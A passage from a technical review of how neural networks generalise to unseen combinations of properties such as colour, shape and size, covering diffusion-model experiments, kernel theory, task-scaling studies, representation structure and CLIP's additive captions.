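The stripes greatly reduced the data the network needed. For a picture N pixels wide, a network trained only on dots needed a number of pictures that grew roughly as N³ to get the position right 90% of the time. With stripes, about 2N stripes and 7N dots were enough, which is about seven dots per column at any picture size. So as the pictures grew, the number of partners per value stayed constant while coverage fell, which favours the weak form of the coverage hypothesis over the strong one. However, this worked only when training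 also showed each value alone, which is unusually easy to do for position. A plain red canvas might do the same for colour, but the experiments didn't include colour.

### The order in which diffusion models learn combinations

Most current image generators are diffusion models. In training, the network receives pictures with added noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, guided by a label or caption. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 followed small diffusion models through training to find out when they could draw combinations that weren't in their training data.

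In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, which gives eight combinations. Following the anchor design, their training set contained large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one property. The network learned these four first. At around the 20th pass through the data, it began to draw blue correctly in untrained combinations that differed from a trained one in a single property. At around the 40th, it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles correctly, which differ from every trained combination in at least two properties. Training on half of the combinations was therefore enough for the network to draw the rest.

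The suddenness comes partly from the scoring. Okawa and colleagues multiplied the scores for shape, colour and size, so a picture scored well only if all three were right. If each property is right half the time, independently of the others, all three are right 12.5% of the time, and if each is right 90% of the time, all three are right 73% of the time. Steady progress on each property can therefore look like a sudden jump in the combined score. In this experiment, colour kept the combined score low because the network kept drawing red, the more common colour, until late in training.

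Another training set contained large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. (The paper's list describes the third kind as small, but its numerical codes and results only make sense if it was large.) The only small objects in training were triangles, and the network drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training that included the missing combinations didn't fix this, and in some cases made the network forget what it had learned. An additive code would have determined all eight combinations from these four, so the network's failure wasn't due to a lack of information.

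Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, attribute part of the order in which a network learns colour and size to how much each property changes the pixels. They trained a network on large red, large blue and small red circles and tested it on small blue ones. The network learned colour sooner when they increased the contrast between red and blue, and size sooner when they increased the difference in size. When size was the stronger signal, the network at first generated something close to a small red circle when prompted for a small blue one. Later in training, its images shifted quite abruptly towards small blue circles. If training had stopped before then, the network would have appeared to store whole combinations of colour and size.

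Park and colleagues also found that the network could draw the missing combination, small blue circles, before it did so on request. Ordinary requests began to work after about 8,000 training steps in some runs and never worked in others. But from about 6,000 steps, every run produced small blue circles when the researchers added the component for "blue" to the internal vector that guides the drawing. Exaggerating the blue value in the request worked from about the same point. A network can therefore have a reusable representation of a colour and still fail on held-out combinations because of how the request is linked to that representation.

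Incomplete labels made this link worse. In an experiment with circles and triangles, Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some of the labels for red triangles. As they changed more labels, the network increasingly treated redness as part of being a triangle, and the images it produced for "blue triangle" became purple and then red. With half of the labels changed, three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps, but exaggerated requests gave perfect accuracy after about 1,000. Captions of real photographs often leave out an object's usual colour, so a network trained on them may have the same problem even when the photographs include the requested combination.

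### More combinations or more pictures

These grids had only two values per property, too few to vary coverage much. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues used larger grids in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), the most direct test of the coverage hypothesis in image generators. They trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on pictures 64 pixels wide. The network received each requested value as a separate item alongside the patches of the picture, so it didn't have to discover the properties itself. The researchers then used simple image-processing rules to check whether each generated picture had the requested values.

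The main grid for colour and shape had eight colours and four shapes (circle, square, triangle and diamond). Sethi and colleagues trained on 8, 16 or 24 of its 32 combinations, with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 pictures in total. At any given total, adding combinations meant fewer pictures of each, and the number per combination ranged from 208 to 1,875.

Accuracy on held-out combinations rose consistently with coverage, but not with the number of pictures of each combination. With 10,000 pictures and 75% coverage, the networks drew both the colour and the shape correctly in every held-out combination. An experimenter with a fixed number of pictures should therefore spread them over more combinations, at least if each combination still gets a few hundred.

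### Eight colours against sixteen

The success at 75% coverage seems to match the threshold that Uselis and colleagues reported for recognisers, but the number of partners could again explain it. To separate the two explanations, Sethi and colleagues also trained on grids with twice as many colours, twice as many shapes or both, using about 15,000 pictures each time. In the table, k is the average number of colours each shape had in training, and a picture counts as correct only if both its colour and shape are right.

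| Grid | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 shapes, 8 colours | 38% (k = 2) | 90% (k = 4) | 100% (k = 6) |
| 8 shapes, 8 colours | 42% (k = 2) | 100% (k = 4) | 100% (k = 6) |
| 4 shapes, 16 colours | 59% (k = 4) | 100% (k = 8) | 100% (k = 12) |
| 8 shapes, 16 colours | 100% (k = 4) | 100% (k = 8) | 100% (k = 12) |

Accuracy was near 40% when training paired each shape with two colours, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Doubling the colours from eight to sixteen at the same coverage also doubled the number paired with each shape. At 50% coverage, this raised accuracy from 90% to 100% with four shapes. At 25%, it raised accuracy from 38% to 59% with four shapes and from 42% to 100% with eight. If the networks had needed a fixed fraction of the grid, doubling the colours at the same coverage would not have raised accuracy.

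The number of colours per shape doesn't fully explain the results either, since settings with four colours per shape ranged from 59% to 100%. Part of that spread may come from the number of shapes per colour. The 59% setting has four shapes, sixteen colours and 25% coverage, which gives 16 training combinations. Since every colour has to appear, each appears with exactly one shape, so colour alone predicts shape. The other three settings with four colours per shape average two or four shapes per colour, and all reached at least 90%.

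The smallest training set has the same problem, with eight combinations for eight colours. The three lowest scores come from the three training sets that are closest to or below the minimum number of cells needed for a connected grid (8 cells against a minimum of 11, 16 against 15, and 16 against 19). Even a perfectly additive network could not determine some held-out combinations from at least two of these sets. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence that networks need high coverage to form separate parts.

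The results don't show which count matters most. Across the twelve settings, the logarithm of k explained 62% of the variation in accuracy, the logarithm of the total number of training combinations explained 60%, and coverage explained 49%. The low-coverage scores also varied greatly between training runs. The 38% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 38 points, and the 100% at 25% coverage comes from a single run. The largest grid had 128 cells, so the experiments don't test whether six partners would still be enough with a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, where they would cover 6% of the combinations.

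The choice of missing combinations mattered less here than in the autoencoder experiments. Sethi and colleagues drew five random halves of the 4-by-8 grid and got 100% on four and 87.5% on the fifth. But random gaps are scattered, whereas the autoencoders failed when a whole range was missing.

Sethi and colleagues scored the pictures but didn't measure whether the activations for colour and shape combine additively, so perfect accuracy doesn't establish that the internal code is factorised. To find out, an experimenter would have to apply the additive fit and the swap test to these networks.

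### Two results labelled 25%

The paper's main table appears to contradict the sweep. For the same four shapes and eight colours at 25% coverage, the table gives 93% for shape and 94% for colour on held-out combinations, while the sweep gives 38%.

The two training sets differ, although they share a label. For the main table, Sethi and colleagues drew a random quarter of the grid, then added a combination for each value the draw had missed. This raised the total from 8 combinations to 11, or 34% of the grid. With 11 combinations, at least one colour must appear with more than one shape. The main table also reports separate scores for colour and shape, while the sweep requires both to be right.

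The scoring can explain only a little of the gap. If shape is wrong in 7% of pictures and colour in 6%, both are right in at least 87%. The extra combinations probably matter more, though the training also differed. The networks in the main table saw only about 3,400 different pictures, but went through them twice as many times.

### Pairs that remain difficult

The main table also covers other pairs of properties. For each pair, the table below gives accuracy on held-out combinations for the property that did worse at 75% coverage (or one of the two if they tied). The percentages at the top are nominal, for the reason just given.

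| Pair | Property scored | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | Colour | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Colour and number of objects | Number | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Shape and number of objects | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

Colour combined easily with shape and position, but shape combined poorly with every property except colour. Results for colour and shape are therefore a poor guide to how much coverage other pairs need. Size and shape were also the hardest pair for the recognisers that Camposampiero and colleagues tested. Sethi and colleagues point out that the same size setting produces a different area for each shape, so the network can't apply one size rule to all of them. Many of the errors were small, however. Two thirds of the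 wrong sizes were triangles of one size that the network drew about 8% too large, when the scoring allowed an error of about 5%.

Shape and number of objects was the only pair for which accuracy didn't improve with coverage on either property. At 75% coverage, accuracy was 10% on shape and 46% on the number of objects. In 79% of the pictures, neighbouring objects touched and merged into one mass, which the scoring rules couldn't match to any shape. The networks drew trained combinations perfectly, so they did fail on new ones, but the failure may have more to do with keeping objects apart than with confusing one shape with another.

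### When one value is out of range

So far every requested value had appeared in training. Sethi and colleagues also requested values that were missing from training, to find out whether an error in one property spreads to the others. If a network handles properties separately, requesting an unfamiliar position should not affect shape, size or colour. They trained one network on all four properties at 75% coverage.

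| Request | Size | Position | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out combination of familiar values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Size outside the training range | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position outside the training range | 80% | 0% | 32% | 100% |

Requesting an unfamiliar size affected only the size in the image. Requesting an unfamiliar position also ruined most of the shapes, even though those shapes were familiar. Colour was still always right. Networks trained on just two properties behaved the same way. For them, an unfamiliar position lowered shape accuracy from 100% to 33%, while colour accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

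*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* reported a similar result in 2021. When one property was outside the training range, the networks usually still inferred most of the others correctly, behaviour its authors called surprisingly modular. The position results add an exception that fits the explanation by Montero and colleagues. Shape and position together determine which pixels the object fills, while colour affects only the colour of those pixels.

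The test for colour is also easier to pass. In 65% of the four-property network's pictures with an unfamiliar position, the object was so malformed that it matched no shape. A malformed red object still counts as red, so colour accuracy can be 100% even when the shape is unrecognisable.

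## Why training does or does not produce a factorised solution

A network can learn to label every combination of colour and shape correctly without representing the two separately. On the four-by-four grid, a code with one neuron per pair can label all 16 combinations correctly, and so can a code with one neuron per value. Both have zero training error, so the data doesn't favour either. If some combinations are missing from training, the two codes can give different answers for them while still fitting the rest. The code a network ends up with therefore depends on how it learns as well as on its data.

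Nearly all the networks discussed so far learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Many solutions have zero error, and gradient descent reaches some of them far more readily than others. Theorists have worked out which ones for a few simple kinds of network.

### Networks whose features stay fixed

In the simplest kind of network, the earlier layers keep fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the weights used to sum their outputs. Theorists call such networks kernel models. Very wide networks and networks with large starting weights behave similarly because their features barely change during training.

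Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, prove what kernel models can do with new combinations. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many values they share, so red is no closer to orange than to blue. The model's answer is then a sum of numbers, one for each value and one for each set of values that occurred together in training. For colour and shape:

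- trained combination: answer = a(colour) + b(shape) + c(colour, shape)
- held-out combination: answer = a(colour) + b(shape)

The model can fit any training set because it has a separate term c for each pair of shape and colour in the training data. For a pair that was not in the training data, it has no such term and can only add a number for the colour to a number for the shape.

### A rule that addition can extend

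Suppose each colour and each shape has a hidden value, and the network has to output the sum of an object's two values. Blue and triangle are worth −1, black and circle 0, and red and square 1. Training includes all the black objects and all the circles, which is the anchor design on a three-by-three grid. The correct output is 1 for a red circle and 2 for a red square, which is missing from training.

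Suppose also that the fixed features include a neuron for each colour, each shape and each pair, and that colour and shape neurons each account for two fifths of the representation and pair neurons for one fifth. The model can get its answer for a red circle from the "red" neuron, the "red circle" neuron or both. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit, which split the answer in proportion to those shares, so two thirds comes from "red" and one third from "red circle". Likewise, two thirds of the answer for a black square comes from "square". For a red square, the model therefore outputs 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33 instead of 2.

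Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. The model has found the right rule, but part of what it learned about red applies only to red circles, so its answers for new combinations are too small. For a family of training sets like this one, they prove that the answers shrink by a constant factor:

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here S is the share of the representation devoted to each property. It is 0.4 in the example and can be at most 0.5. The training set consists of p complete rows and the p matching columns of the grid, so every other value has p partners. The table gives m for two values of S, along with the coverage on grids of two sizes.

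| Partners (p) | m if S = 0.4 | m if S = 0.2 | Coverage, 9 × 9 | Coverage, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 21% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 40% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 69% | 8% |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 99% | 15% |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the grid, so with eight partners the model does equally well whether training covers 99% of a small grid or 15% of a large one. For this kind of model and task, the weak form of the coverage hypothesis is therefore right and the strong form is wrong. The formula also gives the number of partners that is enough, since the shortfall 1 − m is roughly inversely proportional to p.

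Naming a colour is also a task that addition can solve. On a two-by-two grid with one cell missing, the model's score for the correct colour in that cell is 2S² / (1 − 2S²) times its score in the trained cells. This ratio is 0.47 when S is 0.4 and 0.22 when S is 0.3. The model still names the colour correctly, but by a smaller margin, so differences in lighting or position could more easily cause an error. This may partly explain why recognisers do worse on held-out combinations.

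### A rule that addition can't extend

Suppose instead that red and blue belong with squares and circles, and green and black with triangles and stars. The network must output whether an object's colour and shape belong together, but it isn't given the groups. The training data leaves out blue circles, blue stars, black circles and black stars.

A person could work out the four missing answers from the other 12 cells. Blue gets the same answers as red with squares and triangles, so it probably does with circles too. But the kernel model can't get all four right. That would require a(blue) + b(circle) and a(black) + b(star) to be above zero, and a(blue) + b(star) and a(black) + b(circle) to be below zero. This is impossible because the two pairs of sums have the same total, as in Olah's example of black circles and white triangles. By symmetry, the model scores all four missing cells at exactly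 zero.

Coverage here is 75%, so the failure isn't due to sparse data. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that kernel models fail in the same way when inferring A = C from A = B and B = C. These models can infer A > C from A > B and B > C, because they can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other.

Networks that can change their features do not have this limit. Networks that Lippl and Stachenfeld trained from very small starting weights solved the equivalence task. Networks trained this way tend to use few distinct features, so a single neuron came to respond to several pairs, with identical weights for interchangeable items. That neuron then also responded to pairs missing from training.

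### Shortcuts created by missing combinations

In a third task, each input has a colour, a shape and a cue that determines whether the network must classify the colour or the shape. The six colours and six shapes are each divided into groups A and B, and the correct answer is the group of the cued property. The missing combinations all pair a colour from group B with a shape from group A.

If all nine such pairs are missing, the colours in the remaining pairs are mostly from group A and the shapes mostly from group B. A network can then answer "A" whenever the cue selects colour and "B" whenever it selects shape. This shortcut is right in two thirds of the training cases but wrong in every held-out case. If only four pairs are missing, it is right in 56% of the training cases.

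Lippl and Stachenfeld tested convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on versions of this task made from photographs or handwritten digits. All did better than chance when the training set left out one or four colour–shape pairs (covering 97% or 89% of the grid) and worse than chance when it left out nine (75%). The shortcut explains the failure at 75% more easily than a general need for coverage does, because a lack of information alone would leave the network at chance.

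The same types of network also showed the memorisation leak. When they had to add the hidden values of two images, their answers for new pairs were too small but roughly proportional to the correct ones, and more partners in training reduced the shortfall. The leak was worse when the two images overlapped. Lippl and Stachenfeld also measured the representation in the convolutional networks and found that overlapping digits made it more specific to the pair. This gives some support to Montero and colleagues' suggestion that properties are hard to separate when they affect the same pixels. Adding fully connected layers also made the leak worse, as the theory predicts.

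The theory describes these networks only roughly. Their features changed considerably during training, and the measured shortfalls didn't match the formula. Lippl and Stachenfeld use the theory to explain the direction of each effect and don't claim to predict its size.

### Linear networks that mix rules with memory

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) studies networks whose features change during training. It uses deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps, to keep the mathematics exact. These networks can represent only linear rules, but adding layers changes how they learn them.

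In one example from Jarvis and colleagues, eight objects are large or small, square or circular, and red or blue. The network receives these three properties and an identifier unique to each object. It has to output three turns, each left or right, which depend only on the properties, and a further action unique to the object. It can work out the turns from the properties, which they call the systematic solution, or look them up from the identifier.

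The systematic solution needs much less data than one that also relies on identifiers. The three properties vary along only three dimensions, so three suitable objects are enough to determine the rule for the turns. Three objects chosen at random are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. If the network also relies on identifiers, the problem has eight dimensions, and training has to include all eight objects.

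Jarvis and colleagues derive how networks learn over the course of training on a family of such datasets. In every one, an ordinary network trained by gradient descent fails to learn the systematic solution, even though it can represent it. A network divided into modules does learn it, but only if the division perfectly separates the rule-governed part of the data from the rest. They report the same pattern in a convolutional network trained to label handwritten numbers from 0 to 999.

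An ordinary network's departure from the systematic solution can be small. If identifiers are as strong as the other features, the smallest weights that fit all eight objects take 8/9 of each turn from the relevant property and 1/9 from the identifier. With ten properties and 1,024 objects, the identifier's share falls to 1/1,025. This happens because one weight on the property serves every object, while each identifier needs its own weight. The identifiers therefore always contribute something, but they contribute less as the number of different training objects grows.

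### Scaling the number of tasks

Redhardt and colleagues reach a much more optimistic conclusion about ordinary networks. Each of their tasks combines up to K modules from a stock of M, where a module is a fixed matrix of weights. The modules are added together, each multiplied by a number between 0.5 and 1, and the sum becomes the first layer of a small "teacher" network:

output = readout × ReLU((z₁ × module 1 + z₂ × module 2 + …) × input)

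Redhardt and colleagues train a student network to reproduce a teacher's output on some tasks, then test it on others. The student is a plain fully connected network, usually with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and it receives an input and a description of the task. Each task combines up to three of 16 modules, which gives 696 possible sets of modules.

Performance on held-out tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew. The number needed for a nearly perfect score (R² above 0.95) grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks, so larger task families required training on a smaller fraction of their tasks. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than the plain networks. Larger students also did better when they had enough training tasks, even though larger networks have more capacity to memorise. The results were similar when the network had to choose actions in a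 grid world according to a mixture of preferences.

Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of different tasks. They drew fresh inputs throughout training, so each trained task already had a practically unlimited supply of examples. Their findings therefore need not conflict with the recogniser experiments, in which more images of the same combinations didn't help. A pair code can fit more pictures of red squares and blue circles as well as a factorised code can, but it has to store another item for each new combination.

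### Which tasks the training set includes

Redhardt and colleagues also compared six ways of choosing the training tasks. Two were a random selection and one in which every module was equally common. The others each had a deliberate flaw or imbalance:

- One module never occurred in training.
- The modules formed two groups that never occurred together.
- Every task included at least one of a few popular modules.
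- A few modules were rare, each typically occurring in a single training combination.

Leaving out a module or splitting the modules into two groups harmed performance, as expected from the conditions of compositional and connected support. Popular modules did no harm, but rare modules caused a noticeable drop. Redhardt and colleagues chose the numbers of popular and rare modules to hold out a set fraction of tasks, so coverage doesn't explain the difference between these two training sets.

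The result is evidence that modules need not occur equally often, since the network tolerated a large imbalance as long as no module was rare. It also supports the weak form of the coverage hypothesis, in which each value needs enough partners. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise the few combinations in which a rare module occurs, so it does not need to learn the module as a reusable part.

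### How large the general solution has to be

A network that memorises each task needs a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of modules per task. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a general solution can be much smaller. For any permitted error ε, some ReLU network reproduces every task in the family with a number of neurons on the order of

1/√ε + M

Its size therefore grows only in proportion to the number of modules. A weighted sum can combine the chosen modules, but the network then has to multiply the result by the input, which a ReLU network can't do exactly. It can approximate the multiplication using squares, because ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2, and approximate each square with short straight segments. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes ten times as many segments, which explains the 1/√ε.

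The theorem establishes that a compact solution exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. Redhardt and colleagues leave that question open, though they note that training often leads to simple solutions. The advantage of the compact solution is also smaller for coloured shapes than for tasks with many parts. With ten colours and ten shapes, it represents 20 separate values instead of 100 pairs, a modest reduction. A network trained only on colour and shape may therefore gain much less by factorising than one trained on pictures that vary in many ways.

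### Recovering the parts from a scrambled description

In most of the experiments above, the network received the parts of the task separately. Redhardt and colleagues also tried task descriptions that mixed the parts together, including one with only example inputs and outputs. They trained linear probes to recover the module weights from the description and from the student's third hidden layer, then tested the probes on held-out tasks. The R² values here measure how accurate the probes' predictions are, not the additive fit.

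| Task description | Probe on the description | Probe on the third layer | Student on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module weights, unchanged | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Language instruction | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Weights scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Weights with their intervals shuffled | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Example inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

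When the descriptions were scrambled, a linear probe recovered the parts far better from inside the network than from its input, so the networks had evidently learned to unscramble them. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary training can produce separate parts that the input doesn't supply. Conversely, student networks that failed on held-out tasks had often lost the separate parts by the deeper layers, even when the description listed them plainly.

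The probes don't show whether the codes are additive, or whether the network uses the directions the probes read. Uselis and colleagues (2026) proved that success on the whole grid requires additive parts. This makes it more plausible that these networks have them, but the proof assumes stricter conditions than those tested here.

Redhardt and colleagues then looked for the same relationship in four large image generators, FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They prompted each generator for every combination in several families of scenes and used a vision-language model to check the pictures. They also trained probes to recover the requested concepts from the generator's activations, using layers without a direct connection to the text because recovering the request from layers with one would be trivial. In the families of scenes where the probes did better on held-out combinations,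 the generators produced more correct pictures.

This correlation doesn't show that readable parts cause success. The probes read late layers, where the activations partly reflect the picture the generator is about to produce. If it is about to draw the wrong object, the requested one will be harder to read from those activations. "Held-out" also means only that the probes weren't trained on those combinations. No one knows which combinations the generators were trained on.

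### Identical pictures from differently organised networks

The strongest challenge to the idea that good performance leads to well-separated parts is *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025). It proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which concerns networks trained towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent. A representation is fractured if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for the same thing, such as one for red in squares and another for red in circles. It is entangled if changing one property also changes another that should be independent, such as when changing the colour also changes the shape. The paper calls the opposite a unified factored representation.

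Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. A small neural network drew each picture, computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The site made random changes to the chosen networks, sometimes adding neurons, and displayed the results for the next choice. Visitors had no fixed target, and over many generations they found recognisable images.

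Kumar and colleagues took the networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple and rewrote each as an ordinary layered network, without changing what it computed. They then gave copies of these networks new random weights and trained them by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, which the trained copies did almost perfectly.

The inputs are positions in a picture, so each neuron's activations also form a picture, and the researchers could look at the whole representation. In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and continued to the output, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the activations formed an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull matched only in the final layer.

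The researchers also varied individual weights and watched how the picture changed. One weight in the evolved skull network opened and closed the mouth, and one in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, every weight distorted the picture with no clear meaning. In the trained apple network, one weight changed both the apple's size and its stem, and another changed the colour of the stem and the background together.

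Two checks make it less likely that the separate parts existed but went undetected. Varying the weights in random directions, which tests for structure not aligned with single neurons, gave similar results. Networks that used only ReLU also developed irregular activations.

### What a single picture can test

Each of these networks learned only one picture, in which the apple had a fixed size, colour and stem, so nothing in the training data indicated that these properties could vary separately. Training covered a single cell of the grid, which left no held-out combinations to draw and nothing for an additive fit to measure. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two, four, eight or many more skulls, and acknowledge that this might unify its representation.

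The symmetry result is harder to dismiss because the training set included every pixel equally often, so the network had complete evidence that the left side matched the right. It still drew the two sides with different mechanisms. Complete and even coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will use one mechanism for a repeated pattern. This doesn't contradict the coverage hypothesis, which concerns performance, but it does make perfect performance poor evidence of good structure.

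It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to gradient descent. In the evolved networks, symmetry appeared long before the skull, and later changes built on that symmetry. People also chose which networks survived, and may have favoured those that changed in orderly ways. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary method, given a picture as its target, produced more bloated networks than the original search. They therefore suspect that pursuing a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

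Kumar and colleagues' examples from larger models are weaker evidence. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. The later GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, the image generator in GPT-4o could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. The researchers take this as a sign that the model uses two separate mechanisms to draw hands, but it could equally have a single mechanism that it failed to apply to a rare combination. They also report only three images for each request.

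### Training for regular representations

In a follow-up study, *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) try to make gradient descent produce more orderly representations. They add a second network, an autoencoder they call a unified factored organiser, which learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. They train the main network both to do its task and to keep its activations easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct. They reason that regular patterns are easier to compress than irregular ones.

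With this addition, a network trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly developed activations that followed the butterfly's structure much more closely, while its output stayed nearly the same. This shows that gradient descent can reach solutions that at least look more regular, without people guiding the search. But the network again learned only one picture, so the experiment doesn't test whether it can vary the parts independently.

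In a second experiment, which does involve a grid of combinations, a transformer had to divide one number by another modulo 97, where answers wrap round after 96, and was tested on pairs of numbers missing from training. Networks often solve such problems by grokking, which means they fit the training data early but answer new cases correctly only much later. In one run without the organiser, the transformer fitted its training pairs in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on the others. The training pairs stayed the same throughout, so coverage can't explain the change from failure to success.

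When both groups used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, adding the organiser reduced the median number of steps before grokking by a factor of about 12 over eight runs. Without weight decay, the organiser reduced it by a factor of more than 100. These figures count only the transformer's own training steps, so they don't measure the total saving in computation.

A code can be compact without being factorised. Pressure to compress may favour separate parts for colour and shape, because a factorised code needs fewer dimensions than a code with one neuron per pair. But Thorpe's dense code is also compact, and it has no such parts. To find out which kind of code the organiser encourages, an experimenter would have to train networks with and without it on the same coloured shapes, then compare their additive fits and the results of swapping one part.

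### When separate parts are worth learning

*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. On this view, networks learn fragmented solutions by default because many solutions can fit the data and training usually finds a fragmented one first. Once predictions are good enough, training does little to replace it. Unification typically happens only if training strongly favours simpler solutions and the data contains a regularity that the network can discover.

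This account fits most of the evidence. A network that draws one apple gains nothing from separating the apple's size from its stem, but a network that has to perform hundreds of overlapping tasks can reuse each part of its solution many times. Penalties can also encourage factorising, as weight decay does in the division task and penalties on energy use do in the networks of specialised neurons studied by Dorrell and colleagues. It is less clear that a patchwork usually comes first, because some transformers are biased towards factorised codes early in training, even when a joint code would predict the data better.

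Freeborn's conditions are also too general to predict how many combinations a particular network needs. Kumar and colleagues' proposed experiment could make them more precise if the pictures varied size and colour in a grid. An experimenter could train networks to draw apples in ten sizes and ten colours, increasing the number of colours paired with each size from two to ten, with and without a penalty on complexity. If Freeborn is right, networks trained with the penalty should begin to separate size from colour with fewer colours per size than networks trained without it. If Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis holds even for varied data, changing the size should still disturb the colour when every size is paired with all ten colours, even in networks that draw every apple correctly.

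## Testing vision models pretrained on web images

Nobody chooses which combinations a collection of web images contains. Uselis and colleagues (2025) compiled a table of adjectives and nouns from LAION-400M, and most of its cells are empty. Plausible pairings, such as a tiny seat, are rare or missing, as well as nonsensical ones. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, that some kinds of object appear together much more often than others.

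A combination whose cell is empty may still appear in the pictures, because captions leave out much of what is visible. A tiny seat, for example, may well appear in a picture whose caption mentions only the doll's house around it. Even so, web data covers the combinations much less completely and evenly than the training sets in most of the experiments so far, so networks trained on it are a useful test of the strong form of the coverage hypothesis.

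### How CLIP matches pictures to captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for captions, which turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. The score for a caption and a picture is the inner product of their vectors:

score(caption, picture) = text vector · image vector

Training on captioned web pictures raises the scores of matching picture-caption pairs relative to mismatched ones. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the one with the highest score.

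This is the formula for a linear probe, with the text vector as the weights and no added constant. CLIP therefore comes with a ready-made probe for any value a user can put into words. The text vector for "a red object" stays the same whatever the object's shape, so it has to work for rarely photographed red things as well as common ones. Exact sizes and angles are hard to describe in a caption, so experimenters often train ordinary probes on the image vectors for these.

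### What additive captions can't express

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) developed the additive analysis that later studies of these networks use. They started with the text vectors of captions pairing each of three colours with "bike" and "house". They averaged these vectors to estimate a part for each colour and each object, which they call an "ideal word". The ideal word for "green" can differ from CLIP's vector for the word itself because it depends on the captions used. "Green house", for example, has a second meaning that can distort the average, so the method lets experimenters give some words less weight.

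Trager and colleagues proved that the text vectors are additive if and only if the model treats the properties as independent once it has seen the picture:

P(red square | picture) = P(red | picture) × P(square | picture)

The reason is that CLIP converts scores to probabilities with an exponential, which turns sums into products. (The proof assumes that the image vectors span the whole space.)

This independence does no harm when a picture clearly shows one object, but it rules out some correct answers when a picture shows two. Suppose a picture contains a red square and a blue circle. If the text vectors are additive, then

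score(red square) + score(blue circle) = score(red circle) + score(blue square)

The two true captions therefore can't both score higher than the two false ones. A model needs some joint structure in its text vectors to match colours to the right shapes, so a departure from additivity isn't always a fault.

Trager and colleagues also describe a condition weaker than exact additivity, in which the most likely colour is the same whatever shape the caption names. This is enough to name the colour of a single object correctly.

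### Three requirements for a classifier

In 2026, Uselis and colleagues turned to the image vectors and asked what form they must take if classifiers trained on part of a grid are to work on all of it. The image network stays fixed, and gradient descent trains a linear classifier for each property on a permitted set of cells. There are three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of the space gets both of the right labels.
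- Transferability: after training on any permitted set, the classifiers label every cell correctly.
- Stability: the classifiers give a picture the same probabilities whichever permitted set they were trained on.

Transferability already implies divisibility. Uselis and colleagues list divisibility separately because it sets a minimum number of dimensions. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three properties with two values each have eight combinations, so they need a third dimension. In general, K properties need at least K dimensions, however many values each has.

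The main theorem covers K properties with two values each. The permitted training sets are either all sets of 2^(K−1) + 1 cells, just over half the grid, or all anchor designs, which have K + 1 cells. With ten properties, each training set therefore contains either 513 or 11 of the 1,024 cells. If the three requirements hold, the image vectors must be additive, and the steps that change different properties must be orthogonal. Uselis and colleagues also proved the reverse, that vectors of this form meet all three requirements.

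### The proof for two colours and two shapes

On a two-by-two grid, both rules permit the same four training sets, each missing one cell. The argument below follows the published proof but uses distances from the boundary instead of classifier scores.

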